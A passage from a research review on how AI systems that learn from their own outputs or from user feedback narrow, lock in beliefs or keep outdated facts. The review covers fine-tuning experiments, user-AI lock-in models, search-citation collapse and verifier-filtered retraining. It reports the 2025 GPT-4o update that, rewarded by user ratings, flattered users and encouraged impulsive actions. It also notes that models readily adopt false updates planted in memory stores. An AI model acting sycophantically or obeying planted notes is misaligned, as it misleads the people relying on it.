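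DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B showed no such reversal. Its entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 nats over the same amount of fine-tuning, yet all versions peaked between 0.86 and 0.89. They started with success rates of 35% to 41%, so groups with eight identical rewards were much rarer. The most fine-tuned DeepSeek version had lower entropy than the least fine-tuned Qwen version and still learned, which suggests that a model's initial success rate matters at least as much as its entropy.

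Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, found no lasting benefit from high entropy in a model that answers questions about images. Shen prepared Qwen2.5-VL-7B for reinforcement learning on geometry problems either by distillation from a larger model or by one of two variants of supervised fine-tuning. The distilled model began reinforcement learning with roughly five to eight times the entropy of the two fine-tuned models. At that point, its pass@16 on geometry was 2.0 and 5.2 points higher than theirs, although only the larger difference was statistically clear.

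After reinforcement learning, the distilled model no longer had an advantage. Its pass@16 was 73.4%, compared with 72.4% and 73.5% for the two fine-tuned models. On MathVista, a broader test outside the training material, all six models, three before reinforcement learning and three after, scored between 88.5% and 89.7%. The distilled model had also seen 2,101 training problems, including hard ones, while the fine-tuned models had seen only 807. This difference makes it hard to say what caused the higher entropy, but if anything it should have helped the distilled model. Shen did not repeat the training runs, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

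Only one of these experiments used internal feedback for the later training, and its results suggest the opposite. In *Sharpen Before You Adapt*, Zhang and Selvendran (2026) trained five versions of Qwen3-4B for 15 majority-vote updates on unlabelled test problems. One version had been trained with R-Zero, the loop in which one model poses questions for another. Two had been trained with SPIRAL, in which a model plays games against itself and the rules decide who wins, one for 32 steps and the other for 400. The self-distilled version had trained on its own majority answers. The table gives percentage accuracy on competition mathematics, averaged over 16 samples, and entropy in nats per token.

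| Version | Starting entropy | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points | Conversion efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 3.39 | 71.7 | 71.3 | −0.4 | 0.911 |
| Original model | 1.19 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 9.9 | 0.941 |
| SPIRAL, 32 steps | 0.34 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 2.4 | 0.937 |
| Self-distilled | 0.18 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 5.7 | 0.945 |
| SPIRAL, 400 steps | 0.07 | 75.5 | 78.7 | 3.2 | 0.957 |

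Conversion efficiency is a model's average accuracy over 16 samples divided by its estimated chance of at least one success in 16. Models with lower starting entropy tended to end with higher efficiency (rank correlation −0.90). Zhang and Selvendran argue that a model with high starting entropy produces noisy votes and uses many of its few updates to concentrate its answers.

Efficiency is a poor measure of learning, however. A model that always gave the same answer to each question would have an efficiency of 1 even if it had learned nothing, because its average and best results would be equal. The original model gained the most accuracy, despite having higher entropy than three of the others. On GPQA, a set of science questions, it gained 11.8 points, while SPIRAL with 400 steps gained 2.3. Part of this difference is because the original model started lower on both tests and so had more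 room to improve.

Self-distillation is the most direct test, because Zhang and Selvendran used it to lower the original model's entropy on purpose. After the 15 updates, the self-distilled model was slightly less accurate than the original, and its chance of at least one success in 16 samples was 81.1%, compared with 82.0% for the original. Lower entropy had made its answers more consistent but not better. The study used five versions and two random seeds, and the other versions differ in much more than entropy.

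The results seem less contradictory in light of what each reward requires. A model can learn from an answer key only if its samples include both successes and failures, so a model that rarely succeeds and repeats itself has little to learn from. Majority voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one, so a model whose answers are scattered may be rewarded for a wrong answer. Entropy alone does not show which situation a model is in. That fits the earlier majority-vote runs, in which a base model with higher entropy failed sooner than its fine-tuned counterpart.

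### Departing from a default answer

A model can strongly favour one answer and still give another when the prompt calls for it. The refund assistant's habit of answering "30 days" would do little harm if a line in its instructions could override it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model towards one side weakens its ability to take the other on request. They call this ability in-context steerability.

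Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, which express opposite sides of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism. The team trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose one side, with separate runs for each side of six such differences. They then tested the models on unseen questions, with and without an explicit instruction to favour a given side. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides.

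With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions after a small part of the first pass. Steerability declined more gradually but ended near zero in the most heavily trained Llama models. Both effects extended to questions about work and family, which the team had left out of training. Two other common methods, which learn from human preferences instead of target answers, also reduced steerability. They reduced it more when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker.

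Dierking and colleagues next tested whether steering failed because the models couldn't identify the requested side or because they identified it and still chose the other. They showed a model the same two options with a description of one side and asked which option expressed it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed this recognition test. Briefly training the Llama models on recognition questions alone then raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their trained default.

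Such a quick recovery suggests that the training had hidden the models' knowledge of the other side more than erased it. A model got credit for a recognition question only if it was right about both sides, so a model that always picked the trained option would score zero. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with further training. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice with that wording.

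These experiments measure narrowing and responsiveness to instructions, not accuracy, because neither option is wrong. They give a reason to test how the refund assistant responds to instructions as well as what it says by default. An assistant that says "30 days" in every sample may perfectly follow an instruction about the new 14-day policy or ignore it, and its default answers would be the same either way.

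### Taking up a changed fact

Resampling a fixed model can't reveal an event that happened after its training, because the event changes neither the model's weights nor the question. A company's assistant will answer "14 days" equally often whether the company has since cut its return window to 14 days or to 21. One of a thousand samples may well be correct, and pass@k would count the question as solved, but only someone who already knows the policy could pick out the correct sample.

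*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which a model gives an outdated answer even though it learned the newer one in training. Replacing the activity of a single upper layer changed 72% to 85% of these answers. Putting a date at the start of the prompt worked better than the internal edit that the paper develops. Sharpening could plausibly make the newer facts harder to retrieve, but the paper does not test this.

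Anything more recent has to reach the model from outside, usually as a retrieved document. Studies have found very different rates at which models accept a document that contradicts what they have learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 experiment in which models kept the stored answer in 47% of cases with a later one in which they followed the document in 96%. The earlier experiment swapped a name in an existing passage, while the later one used fluent text that supported the new answer. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence.

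*BlindToChange* (2026) cites a study by Kortukov and colleagues, who used real corrective documents instead of invented ones. Updates failed less often than earlier work had suggested, but they failed more often when the document also contained the model's wrong answer. This is a problem for a company, because a natural way to announce the change is "Returns are now accepted within 14 days instead of 30", which repeats the old figure to the assistant.

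Facts that change may also be the hardest to correct with documents. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a conference keynote paper, reports that models followed altered documents less often on facts that change regularly than on facts that never change. One might expect the reverse, since a model should be less certain of a fact that has had several values. The altered documents were deliberately false, so some of the resistance was correct.

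Several recent benchmarks show that retrieving the right document does not guarantee a good answer. *BlindToChange* reports that in HoH (2025), outdated documents lowered the quality of answers even when the current ones were also present. WikiRecentChanges (2026) tests models on facts that have recently changed in a public database. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that a fact might have changed, but this rarely altered their final answer. TRACK (2026) showed that supplying the correct fact could make a model perform worse than supplying nothing, especially when a question involved several conflicts.

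*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agent memory with 100 questions. For 74 of them, the store also held an older, conflicting value. With the whole store in its input, the model correctly answered all 26 questions without a conflict but only 11 of the 74 with one. It did better on those 74 with less text, answering 19 correctly when a keyword search returned at most 64 tokens and 12 when the limit was 256.

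Without stored text, the model answered none of the 74 questions correctly, so the few answers it got right with stored text must have come from the records. The comparison with the other 26 questions overstates the harm from old records, because the model answered 19 of those correctly from its weights alone. The correct answers to the 74 were also invented updates, which probably conflicted with both the model's own knowledge and the older record. A refund assistant would face the same two conflicts if its weights and its old tickets both contained the 30-day figure.

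Making a model more willing to accept updates can also make it accept false ones. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that a model often repeated an outdated fact even when the correction was in the same input. The model usually adopted an update that named the question it applied to, but it did so almost as readily when the update was false. Adopting an update therefore doesn't show that the model recognised it as true. An assistant that trusts any note about returns would learn the 14-day policy immediately, but it would learn a false 90-day policy just as quickly from a customer who managed to write to its memory store.

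### Which links involve internal feedback

Most of the evidence that narrowing reduces adaptability comes from systems that did not learn from their own judgement.

| Ability | Evidence from internal feedback | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Answering unfamiliar questions | Training on small sets of mathematics problems improved some answers outside the set, while longer runs on large sets often collapsed | Rewards based on true answers lowered pass@k at large k |
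| Learning a new task | Majority-vote updates on test problems raised accuracy in four of five versions of one model | Reinforcement learning with outside verifiers and heavy supervised fine-tuning impaired later learning in some models |
| Departing from a default | None | One-sided training on cultural values reduced steerability |
| Taking up a changed fact | None | Models without any such narrowing often kept outdated answers |

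Only the link between sharpening and unfamiliar questions has direct evidence on both sides. For new tasks, the majority-vote experiment measured how well differently prepared models learned from internal feedback. It did not test whether a model already trained on internal feedback could later learn something else. The finding on lost steerability is easier to extend to training on majority answers, because rewarding one side of a cultural difference changes a model's probabilities by the same formula as rewarding one majority answer. But that finding concerns opinions a model can argue from either side, so applying it to facts, such as the length of a return window, is still a guess.

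The experiments on changed facts do not show whether narrowing contributes to the problem. Models that were not trained on their own votes also repeat old values, even when the correction is in their input. Majority-vote training could make this worse by strengthening the old answer, or it could make little difference if the model mostly copies from its input. Comparing how often the same model answers "14 days" when given the 14-day policy, before and after such training, would show which happens.

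## Observations of systems in use, and simulations of their users and sources

Evidence of stagnation from systems in use is much weaker than evidence from experiments. A deployed system's feedback loop runs through its customers and the web, where many other things also change. Field data so far cover only parts of this loop, such as what people typed into a chatbot over a year or what kinds of pages ChatGPT cited. Only mathematical models and simulations cover a complete loop. None of the field sources below follows one deployed system over time while measuring how varied, accurate and current its answers are, so none can show that a system's knowledge stagnated.

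### A model of one AI and its users

In the user route, the refund assistant can treat a belief that its customers got from it as new evidence. When it then repeats "30 days", the customers become more confident, although nobody has learned anything new. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this double counting mathematically, with one AI and N − 1 users who all try to estimate an unknown number, μ.

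At every step, each user makes a new, noisy measurement of μ. The AI receives every user's estimate and each user receives the AI's, but users don't communicate with one another. Each estimate has a precision (one divided by its variance), a measure of the holder's confidence. Both the AI and the users weight estimates by precision when combining them, and add the precisions to get that of the result. Before combining, the AI multiplies each user's precision by a trust factor λ₁, and each user multiplies the AI's by λ₂. A factor of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, and 0.1 means accepting a tenth of it.

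Nobody in the model subtracts their own earlier contribution. If every user holds one unit of precision, the AI receives (N − 1)λ₁ units in total, and each user gets (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ back. When that product is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements dominate. When it is above 1, the echo grows with every round trip. The threshold is therefore

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Qiu and colleagues prove that a group of one AI and its users converges on the true value with probability one if the number of users, multiplied by the users' trust in the AI and the AI's trust in the users, is at most 1. Above that threshold, the probability is zero. With 100 users, mutual trust of 0.1 puts the product exactly at the threshold (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1). At 0.2 the product is 4, and five round trips multiply the weight of the earliest measurements by 1,024. New measurements keep arriving but can't offset that growth. In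 numerical simulations with a product of 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value.

"False" here includes any estimate that differs from μ, even slightly. The early measurements of 100 users average out fairly close to the truth, so the group may end up only slightly wrong but far too confident. That overconfidence would matter more if μ changed, though the model keeps it fixed. After many round trips, new measurements would be weighed against the confidence built up by recycling old estimates. A customer whose return the shop refused on day 20 would have good evidence of the 14-day rule, but it would barely shift the shared estimate.

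The role of N is also questionable. More users make the threshold easier to cross because the AI adds up their confidence as if they had formed their beliefs independently. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to treat the AI as more certain than it claims to be. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to lower their trust as a group grows, and that fact-checking counteracts lock-in. They didn't measure λ₁ or λ₂ for a real chatbot, so the threshold describes a mechanism but doesn't predict when a given system will lock in.

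### One hundred simulated people

The same team then simulated the loop with opinions instead of numbers. Each of 100 agents running on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model acted as an authority, reading all the opinions and sending the agents a summary. The agents revised their opinions according to a preset level of trust in the authority. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

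Opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. In the run about whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court, the agents began in two camps, with an average opinion near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they were tightly grouped around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that opinions converged on extremes across eight runs.

The setup made some narrowing likely, because the agents were copies of one model, were told to consult an apparent expert and received no new evidence. The drift to an extreme is more interesting, because simple averaging would have left the group near 0.5. Perhaps the authority's summaries favoured the more popular side, as the paper says language models generally tend to do. These topics have no agreed correct answer, so the simulation measured narrowing of opinion, not accuracy.

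### A year of messages to a ChatGPT mirror site

For field data, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI models on a mirror site over 12 months. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated and used a model to extract the concepts people wrote about. They arranged these concepts in a tree, with broad clusters near the root and specific concepts at the ends of the branches. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

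The diversity measure is

D = 1 − log E[|T| / |T_uv|] / log |T|

Here |T| is the size of the tree, |T_uv| is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both u and v, and E is the average over random pairs of concepts from the messages. In a tree of a million concepts, D would be 0.5 if the smallest cluster shared by each pair had a thousand concepts. D is 1 when the concepts are completely unrelated and 0 when they are identical.

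Over the year, D fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. Only three of six diversity measures rose for GPT-3.5-turbo, while two fell and one had no statistically clear trend. When the team included all concepts, not just the value-laden ones, D fell for both models. People may also have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, which would change each model's trend even if no one's interests narrowed.

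The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. The team fitted one curve to the data before each switch and another to the data after it, then tested whether the slope changed abruptly. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch, however, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant drop, and one pointed upward.

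A sudden change in who uses the site could explain a sudden kink in the curve, but a gradual change couldn't easily do so. To check this, the team followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each user's identity. Diversity was lower after version updates on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). By contrast, less active users wrote about more varied concepts as they used the chatbot more. This may be because new users discover more uses over time, while dissatisfied ones leave.

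Even a firm result at the switch dates would not establish a feedback loop, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways, any of which could change what people ask. Attributing the change to feedback would require showing that OpenAI had trained the new version on users' earlier messages and that this training caused the drop. The team assumes that WildChat resembles ChatGPT use in general and calls its evidence early-stage. It measured only what users wrote, not whether the models' answers became narrower, less accurate or outdated.

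### Slower and more local updating

If an AI amplifies beliefs by learning from them too quickly, slower updating might help. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, examine this idea in a purely theoretical model, with no field data. People start with one piece of information each, receive no more, and repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their acquaintances and the AI. The AI's output a changes according to

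a(t+1) = ρ·a(t) + (1 − ρ)·m(t)

where m is a weighted average of people's current beliefs and ρ is the share of its old output that the AI keeps. A low ρ means fast updating. The outcome is a kind of accuracy, measured as the distance between the belief that everyone finally shares and the average of all the initial information.

In this example, a majority group is twice the size of a minority group, and links are five times as likely within a group as between groups. The majority's information should count for 66.7% of the final belief. Without an AI it counts for 75.9%, because majority members mostly reinforce one another. The table uses the paper's formula to show the majority's percentage share of influence when an AI trains on the two groups in proportion to their size. Figures closer to 66.7 are better.

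| How much people rely on the AI | No AI | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in both groups | 75.9 | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| 5% in the majority, 95% in the minority | 75.9 | 79.8 | 72.4 |

In the first row, even a fast AI is better than none. In the second, a fast AI is worse than none, because the minority follows an AI that mostly tracks the majority. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. When ρ is below some threshold, practically no choice of training weights improves learning under every level of segregation and pattern of AI use that they consider, while above the threshold a range of choices does. The theorem is about what a designer can guarantee without knowing the network, so a fast AI may still help in particular cases.

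The paper also compares one general system with several local ones, each trained on the group with first-hand information about a topic. In the model, local systems improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with a single general system worsens learning on at least one. A refund system that learns only from the staff who process returns would be a local system. The result depends on knowing which group is well informed, and the model assumes this is known.

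Slow updating does no harm in this model because the truth never changes. It would harm the refund assistant. With ρ = 0.9, the assistant's output would still carry 35% of its old value after ten updates, even if every customer had learned of the 14-day limit on the first day. The theorem therefore supports slow updating for pooling scattered information about a stable fact, but not when a company has just changed its policy.

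### Search answers built on AI-written pages

Search can help an assistant find a changed fact sooner, but some of the pages it finds may come from other AI answers. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, measured how often ChatGPT cited AI-written pages. They submitted about a thousand questions and ran the cited pages through GPTZero, a program that detects AI-written text. It classed 38.9% of the pages as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. For questions that compare products, people or places, the share rose from 41.1% to 45.8%. For more general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, it rose from 20.6% to 27.5%.

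These field data about sources have some weaknesses. The classification includes pages of mixed human and AI authorship, and the narrow error margins don't account for the detector's mistakes. The team wrote most of the questions from search keywords or by hand, so they may not match what people ask. The figures also don't measure how much of ChatGPT's output returns to it, because an AI-written page could come from another model or be based on a company's own notes.

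Druck and Smith simulated that return separately. A model answered a question ten times using real web pages. They had the model expand one or more answers into articles, put the articles among the sources, and repeated the process. New articles replaced all the sources at once in one design and one source per round in another. In the most realistic design, each article joined a growing pool, and a search tool picked the ten best-matching passages. The table covers comparison questions, which count as collapsed when all ten answers name exactly the same items.

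| Design | Model | Questions | Collapsed at start (%) | Collapsed at end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all sources | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3.0 | 88.1 |
| Replace one per round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3.0 | 88.1 |
| Replace one per round | Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 3.3 | 80.0 |
| Replace one per round | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 1.7 | 91.7 |
| Search a growing pool | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 2.0 | 77.2 |
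| Search a growing pool | GPT-5.2 | 742 | 7.0 | 73.9 |

Of the 1,528 simulations, including those with general questions, 79.6% ended in collapse. Control runs without the model's own articles did not collapse. Chance partly determined which items survived. When the team ran a question about the best Twitch streamers nine times, a different set of names survived each time. In a run about the best video games, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten initial answers and in none of the final ones.

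One self-written article could be enough to start the process. After the first replacement, the model cited its own article 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones, according to *AI Search Collapse*, Graphite's own report of the same study. The model's articles also scored higher for directness and organisation, but a gap of 26 percentage points remained after the team adjusted for eight measures of quality. The model may favour its own style, or it may cite the article because it states the answer the model would have given anyway. The team did not separate these explanations, which it could do by adding a self-written article with a different answer.

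The simulations leave out everything else that people publish. In the search design, nearly 30 articles on a single question could join the pool while no new human page appeared. At the start, about 40% of the sources for the comparison questions were already AI-written, yet the ten answers named identical items for only 2% to 7% of the questions. Ordinary AI-written pages had evidently not collapsed those answers by January 2026, though there is no earlier data to show whether the answers had become less varied.

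Graphite advises companies on how to appear in AI search results, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, a news report on the study, mentions this interest and cautions that the simulations don't prove collapse in real search. It also reports that brands already publish pages designed for chatbots to cite, which makes the large number of similar articles in the simulations somewhat more realistic.

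The study measured narrowing and excluded questions with one correct answer, for which identical answers are desirable, as when every search-based answer about returns gives "14 days". The refund assistant is at risk because its own article about the 30-day window could outrank the company's policy page. The simulations did not test whether a model relies on its own article when a current source contradicts it.

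### What user ratings contributed to the GPT-4o update

In a well-documented case involving user feedback, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited the model's agreeableness. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards them. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

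Neither explanation isolates the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its conclusion an early assessment. OpenAI published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. The episode is good evidence that a deployed model became more agreeable after an update that rewarded user approval, but weaker evidence that the ratings were the main cause.

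The checks before release did not catch the model's excessive agreement. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had entered the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well in it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and gave more weight to the positive numbers. OpenAI recognised the problem after about two days of monitoring the full release, including user feedback.

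The change was sudden and OpenAI soon reversed it, so this is not a case of stagnation. The company did not report whether the model's answers became narrower, less accurate or outdated. The episode does make it more plausible that ratings from customers who expect 30 days favour the old answer, which is one step of the user route.

### Why scores for single answers miss narrowing

Most monitoring scores each answer separately and averages the scores. The average doesn't reveal narrowing because it involves no comparison between answers. Suppose 100 customers ask the company's assistant for a gift idea, and any of ten products would suit every customer. The assistant scores 100% whether it recommends each product ten times or one of them 100 times, though the entropy of its recommendations is 3.32 bits in the first case and zero in the second.

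*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a deployed recommendation system whose content became highly repetitive while its standard accuracy measures stayed healthy. Users browsed less deeply and abandoned scrolling more often, but their click rate stayed flat. The operators confirmed the problem one to two weeks after it began, and only by measuring the variety of recommendations within each session. In another example, a ranking system trained on clicks showed increasingly sensational material, which attracted more clicks for it to train on. Nobody noticed for several weeks, until the number of returning users dipped.

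These are field observations, but Pandey does not name the systems or publish their logs, so nobody else can check them. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives more precise figures, citing a case from Pandey's paper in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. These figures should not count as field data, since Pandey says his experimental validation used public benchmarks. The two papers also aren't fully independent, because Pandey labelled incidents for Bajaj's study.

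Bajaj distinguishes failures that operators could detect with the signals they already have from failures that no available signal would reveal. Narrowing is usually of the first kind. A company can check for it by asking its assistant the same questions every week, several times each, and comparing the answers. It would have to judge questions about gifts differently from questions about refunds, which should get uniform answers. Measuring variety alone is not enough, since R-Zero lost accuracy while its diversity measures showed no clear sign of a problem.

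All of these measures can miss an outdated fact when the answer key is outdated too. Pandey reports a related failure in a system that looked up user profiles before approving requests. When the profile service slowed down, the system used stored or default values and wrongly approved some requests, but its logs showed no errors.

Bajaj recounts a public case in which Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline had no such policy, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable. There is no evidence that a feedback loop caused the wrong answer, but the case resembles the refund assistant's problem in that, according to Bajaj, no part of the system compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's current policies before customers saw them.

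## Trials of checks from outside the system

Comparing an assistant's answer with the current policy adds information that the assistant's own probabilities lack. Suppose the refund assistant again starts at 70% for "30 days", 20% for "14 days" and 10% for other answers, and a staff member who has read the policy rejects "30 days". Removing that answer and rescaling the others raises "14 days" from 20% to 67%. Drawing more samples would have reproduced the original split. But a yes-or-no verdict provides at most one bit of information on average, and a rejection helps only if the assistant sometimes produces the right answer. If "14 days" had a probability near zero, someone would have to tell the assistant the correct number of days.

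*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a critic's information matters. Five models each attempted 30 tasks that require specialised knowledge, then tried again, either independently or after feedback. Independent retries met 36.5% of the requirements that the first attempts had failed, and retries after a bare notice of failure met 34.4%. Retries after critiques from a language model that had not seen the grading criteria met about the same share, 36.8%. When the critic had the criteria, retries met 73.8%. Some of that gain probably came from the criteria stating what a correct answer must contain, and a policy document would help the refund assistant in the same way.

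### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

Many outside checks are practical because checking an answer takes far less work than producing it. For example, finding a formula whose derivative is x cos x takes some insight, but a program can check the proposal x sin x + cos x using only arithmetic. It adds up the area under x cos x between 0 and 1, which comes to 0.382, and compares that with how much the proposed formula rises between those points. The proposed formula also rises by 0.382, while the incorrect x sin x − cos x rises by 1.301. LADDER, a training method that He and colleagues cite, checks integrals numerically in this way.

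Software and formal proofs offer an even larger advantage. Writing a program can require long reasoning, but running its tests is quick and gives a definite result. Lean, a proof checker, verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Verifying a proof can take seconds even when a mathematician needed years to find it (He et al.).

He and colleagues argue that such checks stay equally reliable as models improve. The procedures do stay reliable, but each covers only part of what people care about. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Lean can confirm a proof of a statement that mistranslates the original problem.

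For the refund question, checking an answer is no easier than finding one, because both require looking up the length of the company's return window in its policy. The check is valuable because the policy document provides information that reasoning alone cannot.

### Training on a number puzzle

He and colleagues tested whether easy checks could sustain training better than rewards for confidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. In each puzzle, the solver must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, (25 − 7) × 4 is one solution when the numbers are 4, 7 and 25 and the target is 72.

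The team compared three rewards: the average log-probability of the text, the model's own verdict on its expression, and a true score from a program. Only the program's score is external validation, and the team used it as the standard of comparison.

Both models reached higher accuracy when the reward was their own verdicts than when it was log-probability. Around update 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began producing expressions that it wrongly accepted. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of truly correct expressions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from above 60% to over 80% accuracy with either of two checking prompts, but the base version improved with only one.

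He and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It covers one kind of puzzle and models of at most 4 billion parameters, and success with the base model depended on the wording of a prompt. The runs suggest that a model's verdict can be a better reward than its confidence when the check needs only a line of arithmetic. They provide little evidence about outside checks. The earlier comparison on competition problems is better evidence for those, since majority-vote training eventually fell behind training on true labels.

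### Retraining on what a verifier accepts

Real verifiers can be wrong. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse what happens when a model repeatedly retrains on its own data after an imperfect verifier has filtered it. Their setting is linear regression, where

y = xᵀθ* + ξ

Here x is a list of known inputs, θ* is the list of true coefficients, and ξ is random noise with variance σ². The model first estimates the coefficients from real data, then generates new data from that estimate. The verifier accepts or rejects each new point, and the model makes its next estimate from the accepted points alone.

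The verifier's knowledge is a region with centre θ_c and radius r that contains the true coefficients θ*. The verifier accepts a point when |y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c, where σ_c allows for noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. A smaller r makes the verifier more selective. The model receives only the verdicts, not θ_c or r.

The one-dimensional version makes the process easier to follow. The model estimates a single number, and the verifier accepts values between a and b. If x is the current estimate, the model generates values in a bell curve around x, and the next estimate is the average of those between a and b. With unlimited samples and σ = 1, this average is

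T(x) = x + [φ(a − x) − φ(b − x)] / [Φ(b − x) − Φ(a − x)]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. With a finite number of samples, the recursion is x_{k+1} = T(x_k) + η_{k+1}, where η is noise whose variance shrinks in proportion to the number of accepted values.

Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier accepts values from −0.5 to 1.5, and the first estimate is −0.6. The table gives the results without sampling noise.

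| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth | Distance from the verifier's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The first round cuts the error by two thirds, but every later round increases it. The estimate settles at 0.5, the middle of the accepted range, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center". Someone who stopped after one round would conclude that the check worked well.

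For the full regression problem, Yi and colleagues prove that

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + pσ² · Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j

The sum runs from round j = 0 to k − 1, p is the number of coefficients, n_j is the number of accepted points per direction in round j, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The first term reflects the starting distance from the verifier's centre and shrinks geometrically. The second term is sampling noise, which disappears only if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The true coefficients θ* do not appear in the bound.

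In the one-dimensional example, ρ is 0.29, so each round near the centre removes about 71% of the remaining distance. (The paper's formula for ρ uses the sum of the two limits where it appears to need their difference.) A more selective verifier that accepts values from −0.1 to 1.1 has a ρ of 0.11 and brings the estimate to the same 0.5 faster. Without a verifier, T(x) equals x, so the estimate is not drawn toward any value and the noise accumulates.

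### When an imperfect verifier helps

Filtering makes an estimate less variable but pulls it towards the centre of the range the verifier accepts. Suppose the model starts with 100 real measurements, which give an average squared error of 0.01 when σ = 1. If the true value is 0 and the verifier accepts values from −1 to 1, one round with 1,000 accepted values lowers that error to about 0.0011, because the verifier's range adds information about the true value that the measurements lacked.

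As the number of accepted values grows, the squared error approaches the square of the verifier's bias. In this example, retraining therefore helps in the long run only if the bias is below 0.1, the typical error of the original 100 measurements. A company that starts with more good data needs a less biased verifier for retraining to help.

A check that catches errors in only one direction is more dangerous. If the verifier accepts everything above −0.5 and the model starts at the true value of 0, the next three estimates are 0.51, 0.79 and 0.99. Yi and colleagues prove that such estimates grow without limit. A refund check would have the same flaw if it flagged only answers that made the refund window too short, perhaps because customers complain about those.

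### Forty rounds of handwritten digits

Yi and colleagues also tested the theory on an image generator. They trained it on only 500 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. The verifier was a second model trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. It kept the 10% of images of each digit that it rated most realistic.

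The team measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and reflects both realism and variety. Lower scores are better. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the best generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Retraining without a verifier made the images much worse. With weaker verifiers, quality plateaued earlier or declined.

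The generator's results reflect more than 500 images, because the verifier had learned from all 60,000. The experiment is good evidence that accept-or-reject verdicts can pass on much of what a verifier has learned. The verdicts can also pass on its biases. This verifier rejected hard-to-draw varieties of digits more often, which Yi and colleagues give as one reason for the plateau.

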